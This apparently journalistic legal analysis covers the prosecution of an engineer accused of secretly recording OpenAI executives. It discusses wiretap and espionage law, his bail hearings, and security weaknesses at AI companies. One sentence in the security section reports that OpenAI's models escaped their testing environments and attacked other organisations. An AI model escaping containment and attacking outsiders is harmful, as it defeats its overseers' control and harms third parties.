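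"Intentionally" means on purpose. Congress replaced "willfully" with "intentionally" in 1986, and prosecutors do not have to show that a defendant knew he was breaking the law. His motive is also irrelevant, unless he took part in the conversation. A microphone wrapped in toilet paper and left behind a television was not put there by accident, so the main dispute at trial is likely to be about who did it.

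Almost anything that can pick up speech, including a phone, counts as a device, with narrow exceptions such as hearing aids. This helps prosecutors with the laptop recordings that seem to predate the recorder OpenAI found. They would have to show that Alfozan used a device to make those recordings, but not which one.

Prosecutors would also have to prove that the speech was an "oral communication", which section 2510 defines as speech whose speaker expected that nobody was intercepting it, in circumstances that justified the expectation. Executives talking in a closed room that only they and their assistants can book should easily meet this test, though a conversation shouted across an open-plan office probably would not. The defence could ask whether OpenAI's own software was recording or transcribing some of the meetings, as many companies' software does, but agreeing to a known note-taking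 program does not amount to agreeing to a hidden microphone.

Finally, prosecutors need a link to something Congress has power to regulate. The section lists several, and some fit this case badly. One is a device attached to a wire or cable "used in wire communication", which probably doesn't describe a television's USB port. Another is a device that transmits by radio, which would apply if the "live listening" feature in the chatbot prompts ever worked over Wi-Fi. The easiest to prove is that the recording took place on the premises of a business whose operations affect interstate or foreign commerce. OpenAI sells its products around the world, so this should not be in dispute.

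### A recorder left in the executive conference room

The recorder behind the television is legally the simplest case, even though investigators could not read its memory card, because prosecutors can rely on the word "endeavors" in the Wiretap Act. In *United States v. Russell* (1921), a case about an approach to a juror, the Supreme Court read that word as covering any effort to achieve the forbidden result, without the technical arguments over what counts as an "attempt". If judges read the Wiretap Act the same way, someone who hides a working recorder in a meeting room has committed the offence even if the card turns out to be blank.

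Prosecutors do not have to prove that Alfozan lacked permission to enter the room. An executive with a key could commit the same crime by leaving a recorder there and going home. Prosecutors stress the lack of permission because it makes an innocent explanation less likely.

The laptop recordings make the unreadable card less important. Prosecutors could ask a grand jury to add counts for particular meetings. They could also keep the single count and offer the recordings as evidence of the defendant's intent or identity. Federal evidence rules let a jury hear about a defendant's other acts for those purposes, but not to show that he is a bad person.

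Another possible charge comes from Section 2512 of the U.S. Code's chapter on eavesdropping, *Wire and Electronic Communications Interception and Interception of Oral Communications* (2011). The section makes it a crime to build or possess equipment whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secret interception. This would be harder to prove than it sounds, because small circuit boards with microphones are ordinary hobby parts. Prosecutors would have to argue from how someone had programmed the two boards.

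### Meetings he attended

Federal law allows a private person to record a conversation if he is a party to it or if one of the parties has agreed beforehand (section 2511(2)(d)). An engineer who secretly records his own project meeting therefore usually hasn't committed a federal crime. Some of the audio on Alfozan's laptop may be of this kind.

The exception does not apply if the person makes the recording "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". A tort is a civil wrong, such as fraud or the misuse of a trade secret, for which a victim can sue. Breaking a confidentiality agreement is ordinarily a breach of contract, so it would not be enough by itself.

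The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, interpreted this limit in *Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999). A television reporter had taken a job at a telephone psychic company and secretly filmed her co-workers. The judges held that the limit depends on how the person intended to use the recording. It was not enough that the act of recording might have broken another law.

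That ruling matters here because California's law is stricter. Section 632 of the state's penal code makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it. The maximum fine is $2,500 per violation, and a judge can also impose a jail or prison term. Anyone recorded can sue as well. So an employee in San Francisco who secretly records a private meeting with colleagues may break state law but not federal law. Under *Sussman*, the state violation does not remove the federal exception.

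For meetings that Alfozan attended, federal prosecutors would have to prove what he planned to do with the audio. The exception would not protect him if he was collecting trade secrets to sell, but it probably would if he wanted better notes. State prosecutors could charge him under the California law without proving any plan, but only the federal charge has appeared in reports of the case.

He would also stop being a party to a conversation when he left it. If he set a phone to record and then stepped out, the exception would cover only the part he was there for.

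### Meetings he did not attend

Recordings of meetings that went on without Alfozan are the most useful to the prosecution. He was not a party to them, so he needs someone else's consent to rely on the exception. Without that consent, the offence was complete when he made the recording, and prosecutors do not have to show that he meant to sell, share or even listen to the audio.

Prosecutors appear to have chosen their words to counter two possible defences: that Alfozan took part in the meetings, and that a colleague agreed to the recording. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) quotes them as writing that the evidence "strongly suggests" he recorded many meetings that he "had no authority to, and did not, attend". They added that he did so without notice to, or permission from, "anyone at OpenAI". If a jury accepts both statements, both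 defences fail.

One small gap remains because federal law requires only one party's consent, and some of the people in those meetings did not work for OpenAI. In theory, a visitor, such as a member of the foreign delegation whose meeting is on the laptop, could have agreed to the recording. The defence seems unlikely to argue this, because it would mean that Alfozan had a private arrangement with one of the visitors.

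Prosecutors may also have trouble playing the recordings in court, because Section 2515 generally keeps unlawfully intercepted speech out of trials. It would be odd, though, if a rule meant to protect victims made eavesdroppers harder to convict. Only people who took part in the conversation or were the target of the recording can ask a judge to suppress it, so Alfozan would struggle to do so for a meeting he didn't attend. The executives could object, but OpenAI reported the case to the FBI and has little reason to obstruct it. Prosecutors could also prove much of what they need without the contents, using file dates, calendars and testimony from people who recognise the voices.

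### The more serious offences

Three offences fit the suspicions that officials have described, and each differs from the recording charge mainly in what the defendant had in mind.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove about purpose | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Interception (section 2511) | None, if he was not part of the conversation and no party consented | 5 years |
| Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | He meant someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and meant or knew that the owner would be harmed | 10 years |
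| Economic espionage (section 1831) | He meant or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent working for one | 15 years |
| Acting as an agent of a foreign government (section 951) | He knowingly agreed to act under a foreign government's direction or control | 10 years |

None of the four requires proof that another person received OpenAI's information. Prosecutors admit they do not know whether Alfozan shared the recordings, but that is therefore less of an obstacle than it might seem. Proof that he shared them would still be the best evidence of what he intended.

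### Theft of trade secrets

The federal definition of a trade secret includes business and financial information in any form, so it can cover what executives say aloud about an unreleased product. But prosecutors would have to identify particular trade secrets and prove that each one was secret and valuable, that OpenAI made efforts to protect it, and that it was connected to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce.

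Prosecutors have so far referred only to "what may be trade secrets", according to Bot Mutiny. Plans for a new model, or the price OpenAI was willing to pay a supplier, would very probably qualify as trade secrets, but an hour of executives discussing a competitor's announcement might contain none.

The photographs are better evidence on this point than the audio. Section 1832 includes "photographs" and "uploads" in its list of ways to take a secret. Prosecutors allege that he photographed confidential partnership documents and, as Moon reported, uploaded files to Dropbox. A term sheet for an unannounced deal is a plausible trade secret, and he would have had the chance to read it before photographing it.

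Prosecutors also say they found AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, and that Alfozan had sorted the transcripts by date and content, according to Focal News. If he did, he would have known roughly what they contained, which would make it difficult for him to argue that he had gathered secrets without realising it.

The missing element is the plan to benefit someone. The law covers an economic benefit to "anyone other than the owner", so the beneficiary could be Alfozan himself as well as a competitor or a foreign government. A message offering the material to an investor would be enough, and so would a business plan that relied on it. Wanting to know what his bosses were saying, for reassurance or out of curiosity, would not be enough.

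A trade secret charge would also expose OpenAI's secrets to the defence, which would have to examine them to contest the charge. Prosecutors already oppose the defence's plan to review the evidence with Claude, an AI model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, according to *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026). Judges can limit who sees such material and close parts of a hearing, but OpenAI would still rely on other people to keep its secrets.

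### Economic espionage and the Ding case

Economic espionage is stealing trade secrets with the intent to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors still have to prove that the information was a trade secret, but they do not have to prove that the owner would be harmed or that the benefit would be economic. The intended beneficiary can also be a "foreign instrumentality", which includes a company that a foreign government substantially owns or controls. Humain, the state-owned Saudi AI company, would probably qualify, but prosecutors have not alleged that Alfozan dealt with it.

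Investigators were considering an economic espionage charge in October, according to EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026). EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but its account fits the prosecutors' warning about additional charges. Investigators were trying to determine whether Alfozan planned to share company information with Saudi officials. The allegation that best supports this charge is that he asked about OpenAI's meetings with those officials, but nothing public shows that he intended to pass on what he learned.

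Sending trade secrets to a foreign country is not enough by itself to prove economic espionage. In February 2026 a grand jury in the same federal district charged three Silicon Valley engineers, Samaneh Ghandali, Mohammadjavad Khosravi and Soroor Ghandali, with stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies. Confidential data went to unauthorised locations that included Iran, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. The *Indictment* (2026) contains 13 counts of trade secret theft, attempted theft and conspiracy, one of obstruction and none of economic espionage. Prosecutors may have lacked evidence that the engineers meant to help the Iranian government, or may have preferred a simpler case.

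The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, shows what evidence of that intent can look like. A grand jury first indicted him in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 the Department of Justice announced a new indictment that raised the total to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Prosecutors said that between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to train AI models. He copied text into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and sent them to a personal cloud account.

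The uploads showed that Ding had taken the information, but the espionage counts depended on what he was doing in China. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He also applied to a talent programme backed by the Shanghai government, and wrote that he wanted to help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure. That was written evidence of his purpose, and prosecutors did not need to show that Chinese officials had received any files. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026.

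Like Ding, Alfozan was an engineer who allegedly had an offer from his home country, an outside business role and a personal cloud account. Prosecutors have a weaker case about the secrets themselves, because Ding took technical documents that experts could examine one by one, while much of what Alfozan allegedly collected is conversation. They may have a stronger case that the company protected its secrets. Ding's defence argued that Google had left its documents open to too many employees, but OpenAI restricted its conference room to a small group.

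Prosecutors have disclosed nothing like the talent programme application. The closest is Alfozan's reply of "100" to the royal who wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him, but that was about where he would work. If the laptop or the Dropbox account contains a proposal to a Saudi ministry or company that draws on OpenAI's plans, the cases would look much more alike.

### Acting as a foreign agent and the Twitter case

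Section 951 makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General. Prosecutors sometimes use it in cases that look like spying but involve no classified documents. The information involved does not have to be secret or valuable, so a report on who attended a meeting could be enough.

Prosecutors must prove that the defendant agreed to work under a foreign government's direction or control. In *United States v. Rafiekian* (2021), which concerned a businessman accused of working for Turkey, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Virginia, said that a person must do more than act in parallel with a foreign government's interests. The ruling does not bind judges in California, but it follows the wording of the law closely. On this reading, an engineer who collected information because he thought it would please Riyadh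 would not be an agent unless someone there had asked him to and he had agreed.

The alleged WhatsApp messages and the contact with the communications ministry show that Alfozan knew people who could have given him instructions, but prosecutors have not disclosed an instruction. The royal allegedly asked him to leave OpenAI and move, which is not a request to do anything in the United States on a government's behalf.

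Prosecutors told the court in October that Alfozan had "what appears to be considerable support from a foreign government" (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*). They were arguing that he could afford to flee, not that he had been taking orders. Judge Tse granted bail in November, citing insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post.

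The case against the two former Twitter employees included something missing here, evidence tying an employee to a foreign official. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's relationships with prominent users in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer at the company. Evidence at Abouammo's trial showed his relationship with an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. The aide gave him a luxury watch in London. Abouammo looked up information about accounts that the Saudis wanted to identify or silence, and then received about $300,000 through a bank account in Lebanon. When FBI agents asked about the money, he gave them a false invoice.

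A jury convicted Abouammo on 9 August 2022 of acting as a foreign agent and of other offences, including fraud, money laundering and falsifying a record. It acquitted him on several fraud counts. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentencing, which the U.S. Department of Justice listed for 26 June 2025. In December 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether prosecutors could try him in San Francisco for a false invoice he created in Seattle. That question does not concern the foreign agent conviction. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia in 2015, soon after Twitter confronted him, and has not stood trial.

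Payments after a request are strong evidence of an agreement, because few people send money to a stranger just because they share the same goals. Prosecutors have not described any payment to Alfozan for information. A senior job in Riyadh could show an agreement as a watch or a bank transfer would, if the messages made the job conditional on what he brought with him. The quoted messages contain no such condition, but prosecutors have released only a few lines from a correspondence that allegedly lasted nearly two years.

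### Could prosecutors still add charges?

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a new indictment. When KQED reported on the case on 3 December, the accusation was still that Alfozan had used a secret device to record communications. Grand juries meet in private and courts can seal an indictment, so a new charge could exist before the public hears of it.

US District Judge Vince Chhabria, who also presided over Ding's trial, set Alfozan's trial for 20 January 2027 after the defence asked for a speedy trial. According to Constantin, Chhabria was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should, and prosecutors had until 24 November to hand over FBI reports. The early date helps Alfozan in one respect, because prosecutors have only a few weeks left to review the audio and decide whether to bring a larger case. In Ding's case, they took almost a year to add the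 espionage counts.

Prosecutors do not have to finish investigating by January. The constitutional rule against trying someone twice for the same crime would not normally stop a later trade secret prosecution, because each crime has an element the other lacks. Interception requires a device and private speech, while trade secret theft requires a trade secret. Prosecutors generally have five years after a federal crime to bring charges, so they could try Alfozan for the recordings first and keep looking for a recipient.

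## Why was he released after the disclosures, and why do prosecutors want him back in custody?

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse agreed to release Alfozan on 24 November 2026, one day after prosecutors described the recordings on his laptop. A bail hearing is mainly about whether a defendant will come back to court, and the recordings had little bearing on that. Tse said prosecutors had no evidence of spying, and he decided that the one charge they had brought did not justify keeping Alfozan in jail. Prosecutors want a district judge to reverse that decision. They argue that Alfozan has as much reason to leave for Saudi Arabia as he had in October, when Tse refused him bail.

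### The test for keeping a defendant in jail

The Bail Reform Act of 1984 (section 3142 of Title 18 of the US Code) makes release the default. A judge must choose the least restrictive conditions that will "reasonably assure" the defendant's return to court and other people's safety, and can order detention only if no conditions would do so.

Prosecutors can ask for detention only on certain grounds. A charge of violent crime, a major drug offence or one of a few other categories entitles them to a detention hearing. Interception is not on that list, so they had to claim a "serious risk" that Alfozan would flee or obstruct justice. In *United States v. Twine* (2003), the Ninth Circuit said that outside the listed categories a judge cannot jail a defendant before trial just for being dangerous. A national security concern therefore counts towards detaining Alfozan only if it shows he is more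 likely to flee.

To have a defendant detained as a flight risk, prosecutors must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that there is a serious risk of flight and that no conditions would control it. The judge can find a serious risk without finding that the defendant would probably flee.

Judges have no formula for measuring the risk. They look at the offence, the strength of the evidence and the defendant's history, including family, work, money, length of residence and any missed court dates. In *United States v. Motamedi* (1985), the Ninth Circuit overturned the detention of a comparable defendant, an Iranian citizen accused of illegal exports to Iran. The court said that foreign citizenship is relevant but not decisive. It also called the weight of the evidence the least important factor, because a judge who relied on it heavily would come close to punishing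 someone before trial for looking guilty.

Strong evidence still matters indirectly, because a defendant who expects to be convicted has more reason to flee, especially if he expects a long sentence. Alfozan faces at most five years, and the federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow, would probably recommend far less for a first offender.

### The tickets to Riyadh

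At the hearing on 19 October, prosecutors relied heavily on Alfozan's travel plans. The family had one-way tickets to Riyadh via Istanbul for 12 October. Prosecutors wrote that he had been "mere days" from absconding when the FBI arrested him, Ortutay and Marcelo reported. Prosecutors also pointed out that Saudi Arabia has no extradition treaty with the United States. Tse said the case would be over if Alfozan left, according to 凤凰网, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

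Alfozan's lawyers said the family planned to spend his paternity leave of about two months in Saudi Arabia and then come back, so "absconding" is a loaded word for the trip. They said he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation of the recorder, which puts the purchase before mid-September. If so, he was not reacting to the recorder's discovery, because OpenAI staff did not find it until 30 September.

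That argument is weaker now than it was in October. The folders on his laptop begin on 8 September, so the recording may already have started when he bought the tickets. The trip also does not fit well with another defence point, that he had an interview for US citizenship in November, which would have fallen in the middle of his leave. He could have flown back for the interview or moved it, but the one-way tickets and the note about finding an apartment in Riyadh suggest a longer stay.

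Even so, the defence could cite Alfozan's ties to the United States. He had lived there for 15 years and had a home in the San Francisco suburbs. Pernik, his first lawyer, told Tse that Alfozan was an immigrant, not a visitor or a tourist, and was weeks away from citizenship.

### His family's departure

Alfozan's wife and son left the country the day after his arrest. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for their one-way tickets.

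Accounts of the bookings differ. The Jerusalem Post reports that the official booked another flight after an earlier one was cancelled, and seems to say that the Saudi government had booked the family's flights from the start. Ortutay and Marcelo report that Alfozan booked the 12 October flight himself and that Saudi officials bought new tickets after his arrest. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays WIRED's reporting, the Saudi government bought tickets for a few days after the arrest, but lawyers for both sides said his wife left sooner. The account in which Alfozan booked the original trip himself is more favourable to him, because the Saudi officials' help would then have been a response to his arrest.

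In every version, his case for bail was weaker once his wife and baby were in Saudi Arabia, because he had a reason to go there. If they had been waiting at home in California, they would have been among the best reasons to release him.

Their haste could have an innocent explanation. A woman with an infant, whose husband was in jail and whose chatbot account was part of the FBI's evidence, might well want to be with relatives. But she was also a possible witness to who typed the prompts about the recorder, and prosecutors cannot easily question her in Saudi Arabia.

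### The consulate's offer to pay

The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles wrote to the court offering to cover Alfozan's entire bail. Tse asked whether it would still pay if he set bail at $10 million. "I find that problematic," he said. "Seems like a blank check." According to KQED, he called the amount on offer "possibly limitless".

The letter probably did Alfozan more harm than good. Bail deters flight because the defendant, or someone he cares about, loses the money if he runs. A government that can easily afford any amount would hardly notice the loss, and Alfozan would lose nothing. Under the Bail Reform Act, a judge must refuse money or property as security if, because of its source, it would not reasonably assure the defendant's return.

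Prosecutors also argued more broadly that the Saudi government was offering unconditional support, citing the consulate's willingness to work with a bail bonds firm. They argued that if Saudi officials would pay any sum to get him out of jail, they might also help him get home.

A case in Portland, Oregon, gives that fear some basis. The Oregonian reported that the Saudi consulate helped pay the bail of Abdulrahman Sameer Noorah, a student charged with manslaughter after a fatal hit-and-run in 2016. About two weeks before his trial in June 2017, he cut off his ankle monitor and disappeared. He later turned up in Saudi Arabia.

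However, Saudi officials have made similar offers for people who had no secrets to give them. Emirates 24/7's *Saudi man denied bond after $2M posted by govt* describes Ziyad Abid, a former student in Missouri accused of hiring his roommate to kill a bar owner. The Saudi government put up $2 million for his bond. A judge kept him in jail anyway, reasoning that no amount of money could stop the US government from deporting him before trial.

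EconoTimes' *Judge Denies Former OpenAI Engineer Bail Despite $1 Million Asset Pledge* (2026) reports that Alfozan pledged $1 million in assets in addition to the consulate's backing. His lawyers proposed that he stay at home, wear a GPS monitor and surrender his passport. Prosecutors replied that he had savings from a decade of well-paid technology jobs and at least two Saudi bank accounts. After an hour-long hearing, Tse ordered him held.

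### The second request for bail

Rizk, the new defence lawyer, asked again for Alfozan's release in the week before the 24 November hearing. Under the Bail Reform Act, a judge can reopen a detention decision if new information bears on whether release conditions would work. In October, prosecutors had raised the possibility of more serious crimes, and Rizk could now offer as new information that weeks of investigation had not confirmed it.

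Rizk said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of what he called "the speculation" that his client was an unregistered Saudi agent, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (EditorDavid, 2026). He did not claim that the original evidence had collapsed.

Prosecutors opposed the request in November, saying the investigation was unfinished. They argued that the request "blithely dismisses the seriousness" of the charge and that Alfozan was still a flight risk because of his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia".

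An unfinished investigation is a weak reason to keep a person in jail. Most federal investigations continue after an arrest, so if the possibility of future evidence were enough, prosecutors could hold almost anyone. The rule on new information also applies to both sides, so prosecutors can ask the judge to reconsider if investigators find a message offering the recordings to a Saudi official.

### Why Tse changed his mind

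Tse said that a case limited to intercepting oral communications did not justify keeping Alfozan in jail, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), an AFP story that relays the New York Times. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said on 24 November. "The government doesn't have that." He also found no imminent risk of flight, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), which cites CNBC.

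The Jerusalem Post goes too far when it writes that prosecutors presented no proof of ties to the Saudi government. Tse's remark was about spying, and a person can have close ties to a government without spying for it. Tse himself discussed the consulate's letter in October.

Several things had changed since the first hearing, though not all of them helped Alfozan.

| | 19 October | 24 November |
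|---|---|---|
| Security for the bond | His own assets and the consulate's backing | $500,000 from him, with three friends guaranteeing the rest |
| Evidence of recording | Camera footage, chatbot prompts and an unreadable memory card | The same, plus hundreds of audio files |
| Evidence of spying for Saudi Arabia | Messages about a job, but no alleged instruction or payment | Still no alleged instruction or payment |
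| Trial date | Not set | 20 January 2027 |

The audio files made a conviction more likely, which on its own would make him more likely to flee. But they were evidence of the offence he already faced, so they did not increase the maximum sentence. The larger threat in October was that prosecutors might soon charge him with a more serious offence, and by late November they had not.

The change in who guaranteed the bond may have mattered as much as the "spy story" remark, although it gets less attention in reports of the hearing. Friends who would feel the loss replaced a government that would not, which answered the objection Tse had raised several times in October. Alfozan's offer of his own money had failed the first time, so the friends' guarantee may have made the difference.

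### The terms of his release

The bond is $1 million. Alfozan has to pay $500,000, and three long-term friends guarantee the rest. If he flees, the court can keep his money and pursue his friends for the other $500,000. Judges value guarantees like this because many defendants who would give up their own savings would hesitate to ruin a friend.

The weakness of this arrangement is that a government willing to pay any amount of bail in October could quietly repay Alfozan and his friends after he escaped. The friends would need a lot of trust to risk $500,000 on this, but Tse could not rule out repayment.

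Alfozan was due to leave the Santa Clara County jail on Wednesday 25 November and wait for trial at his home in Millbrae, a suburb next to San Francisco International Airport. He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. He would struggle to board an international flight under his own name, because airlines send passenger details to US border officials before departure.

An ankle monitor shows officers where the wearer is and alerts them if he removes it, which gives them a chance to catch him before he crosses a border, but it cannot physically stop him. Giving up his passport would make it harder for him to leave, but the Saudi authorities could issue him another travel document. He would therefore probably need help with papers or transport to escape, and the Saudi government is the most obvious source of both.

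### The motion to revoke

Prosecutors asked a district judge to cancel the release on 25 November, the day Alfozan was due to leave jail. Their "motion to revoke" challenges a magistrate judge's decision to release him. Prosecutors can also file such a motion when a defendant breaks the rules of release, but that is not the basis for this one. In an unrelated case in the same district, the US Attorney's Office's *United States' Memorandum in Support of Appeal of Release Order* (2025) calls this kind of request an "appeal" in its title and a "motion to revoke release" at the foot of the page.

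In this procedure the district judge decides the question again from the beginning, which lawyers call de novo review. An ordinary appeal court would give some weight to the first judge's view of the facts. A federal trial court in Washington noted in *United States v. Lam* that its own appeals court had not settled which standard applies, but that every other circuit to consider the issue had chosen de novo review. The Ninth Circuit did so in *United States v. Koenig* (1990), and that ruling also allows the district judge to hear new evidence.

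That standard helps prosecutors, because they don't have to show that Tse made a mistake. It also limits their argument that Alfozan has little incentive to stay, "equally now as he was when the magistrate court initially ordered him detained". The argument is a fair challenge to Tse, who reached two different results in five weeks, but a district judge owes no more deference to the October ruling than to the November one.

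Rizk responds that Alfozan has complied fully with his release conditions and is not a flight risk, according to Focal News. Compliance is some evidence that he won't flee, but he had been out of custody for only about eight days by the 3 December hearing, and someone planning to escape would also obey the rules until he was ready to leave.

District judges sometimes overrule magistrate judges in these disputes. In 2024 Patricia Tolliver Giles, a district judge in Virginia, ordered the detention of Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst whom a magistrate judge had agreed to release a week earlier. ABC News' *Judge orders CIA analyst accused of Israel-Iran leak held pending trial* reports that Rahman was charged with disclosing top secret information about a planned Israeli attack on Iran. Prosecutors in San Francisco want Alfozan detained too, although their national security allegation against him is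 still a suspicion rather than a charge.

The hearing on the motion was scheduled for 1 p.m. on Thursday 3 December in San Francisco. News reports up to 5 December do not give its outcome. If the judge granted the motion, Alfozan would normally stay in jail until his trial. If the judge denied it, Tse's conditions would remain in force. Either side could then appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

### How likely is he to flee?

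Prosecutors have the better argument about Alfozan's incentives. Much of what tied him to California in October is now gone or in doubt. OpenAI dismissed him, so he has no job and no more stock to wait for. His citizenship application is unlikely to succeed while he faces a felony charge, and a conviction could lead to his deportation. His wife and son are in Saudi Arabia, where a member of the royal family has allegedly been urging him to take a job.

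He would still lose a great deal by fleeing. He would be a fugitive, unable to return to the country where he has spent most of his adult life and at risk of arrest in any country that would extradite him to the United States. His friends could lose $500,000. If he stays, he faces a single count that may bring a fairly short sentence. He has also asked for an early trial, which a defendant who was only trying to delay would not usually do.

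The absence of a "spy story" matters to this calculation, but less than Tse's remark suggests, because an engineer who never worked for Saudi Arabia could still decide to go home and stay there. It matters mostly because he would need help from Saudi officials, who would have a strong motive to extract an agent who could testify about them. They would have much less reason to risk a dispute with Washington over a citizen who had recorded his employer for his own purposes.

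On the public evidence, the risk that Alfozan will flee is serious, but prosecutors also have to show that an ankle monitor, a large bond and three guarantors could not control it. Their best evidence is the consulate's offer, which is ambiguous because a consulate can lawfully pay a citizen's bail without being willing to smuggle him out of the country illegally. Release seems defensible for the eight weeks between 25 November and the trial, although another judge could reasonably disagree. A trade secret charge would weaken the case for release because its longer maximum sentence would give Alfozan a much stronger reason to flee.

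## What does the case show about security at AI companies?

If the allegations are true, an engineer recorded OpenAI's executives for about three weeks before anyone noticed, without needing the files that AI companies guard most closely. OpenAI acted quickly once its staff found a recorder. Most of the defences that might have stopped the recording sooner are cheap, ordinary office security measures. The more ambitious ones involve monitoring what employees ask and whom they know, which would reduce the openness that helps the company attract researchers.

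### What a conversation can reveal that a file cannot

Much security planning at AI companies focuses on protecting model weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to attack weights and recommends keeping them on few systems and letting few people reach them. In May 2025 OpenAI's competitor Anthropic announced limits on how quickly data could leave the computers holding its weights. Because weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them under such limits.

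Limits like that do little to protect recorded speech. At a typical compression rate, 160 hours of talk takes up two or three gigabytes, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model can take up a thousand.

Weights also reveal only what a company has already built, while executives discuss what they plan to build next and what they tried and gave up. The failures may be the most useful to a competitor, since companies rarely publish them and they leave little trace in the finished product. If a rival learned that OpenAI had spent six months on a method and dropped it, the rival could avoid spending that time itself. Knowing how well an unreleased model performs would help a rival decide when to launch its own and help a foreign government judge how soon it has to respond.

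In safety discussions, executives may talk about a weakness in a model that an attacker could exploit before anyone fixes it. They may also argue about whether the model is fit to release, which someone could use to embarrass or pressure the company. Discussions about customers and governments can reveal the company's negotiating position.

Still, stealing the weights of a leading model would probably do more damage than leaking recordings of meetings. A recording doesn't contain enough to rebuild a model, and the plans discussed in it go out of date. A company that learns of a leak can also change its launch date or its offer, but it can't get stolen weights back.

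OpenAI's October assurance covered weights, source code and customer data, which are the usual security priorities. Recorded meetings and photographs of partnership terms fall outside those categories.

### How well did OpenAI detect it?

OpenAI staff found the recorder behind the television about two days after someone installed it, but it is not clear how. Lacsina, in *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*, credits security personnel, while the Department of Justice refers only to "OpenAI personnel". Two days would be a good result if a routine search found the recorder, but luck if someone just happened to look behind the television.

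The rest of the record looks worse for OpenAI's security. The dated folders that prosecutors describe begin 22 days before the discovery, and there is no public sign that OpenAI knew about any recording in that time.

His alleged questions to the company's internal assistant began even earlier, in mid-August. According to a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, he used the tool to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. OpenAI should therefore have a log of at least some of these questions and their answers. Gioino asked OpenAI whether the prompts had alerted it before it found the recorder, but the company had not replied by the time Fortune published.

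The questions look sinister now because of what staff later found, and that hindsight makes it easy to judge OpenAI too harshly. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, one of them a spy, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones each month. Investigators would get about 50 false alarms a month and at most one real one. Checking the flagged questions against camera footage would narrow the list, but someone would have to make that comparison.

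OpenAI responded well after the discovery, and agents arrested Alfozan nine days later. But the quiet investigation may have allowed further losses, because prosecutors date the alleged photographs of partnership documents to 5 October. If OpenAI already suspected him by then, it was accepting that risk to gather better evidence.

### The warnings before the arrest

Several former employees told Reuters they were not surprised by the recorder. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, including with top leaders and the board. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

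Their main complaint was that too many people could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could read the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size once gave some protection, but AI agents can now search that much material. Similarly, a document that any employee may open but few would come across is much less private once an assistant like the one Alfozan allegedly used can find it on request.

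OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository contains only part of its code and none of its model weights. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had also used "information tenting" while developing its o1 model, which meant staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues who had been cleared for it. Such a rule reduces what people overhear, but it doesn't protect against a microphone in a room where everyone is cleared.

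The employees' warnings were mostly about software, as were those in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). That article, a New York Times report from the day before staff found the recorder, described two employees who emailed executives about weak security around model testing. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. OpenAI's models later escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations. This is some evidence of the company's priorities, but nobody has reported a warning about bugged meeting rooms.

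Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. That plausibly explains why a company would put off rebuilding its code repository, which takes engineers away from other work, but it is a poor excuse for leaving the executive conference room without a camera.

### What has OpenAI changed?

In its October statement announcing Alfozan's dismissal and the referral to the FBI, OpenAI said it had identified "that a specific employee had planted" the device, a claim prosecutors have to prove at trial.

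OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann, asked about the earlier warnings, told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders as well as outside attackers. She said its recent actions "show that programme doing its job". Her claim is fair for the days after 30 September but hard to reconcile with the weeks before, although she spoke before prosecutors described the laptop.

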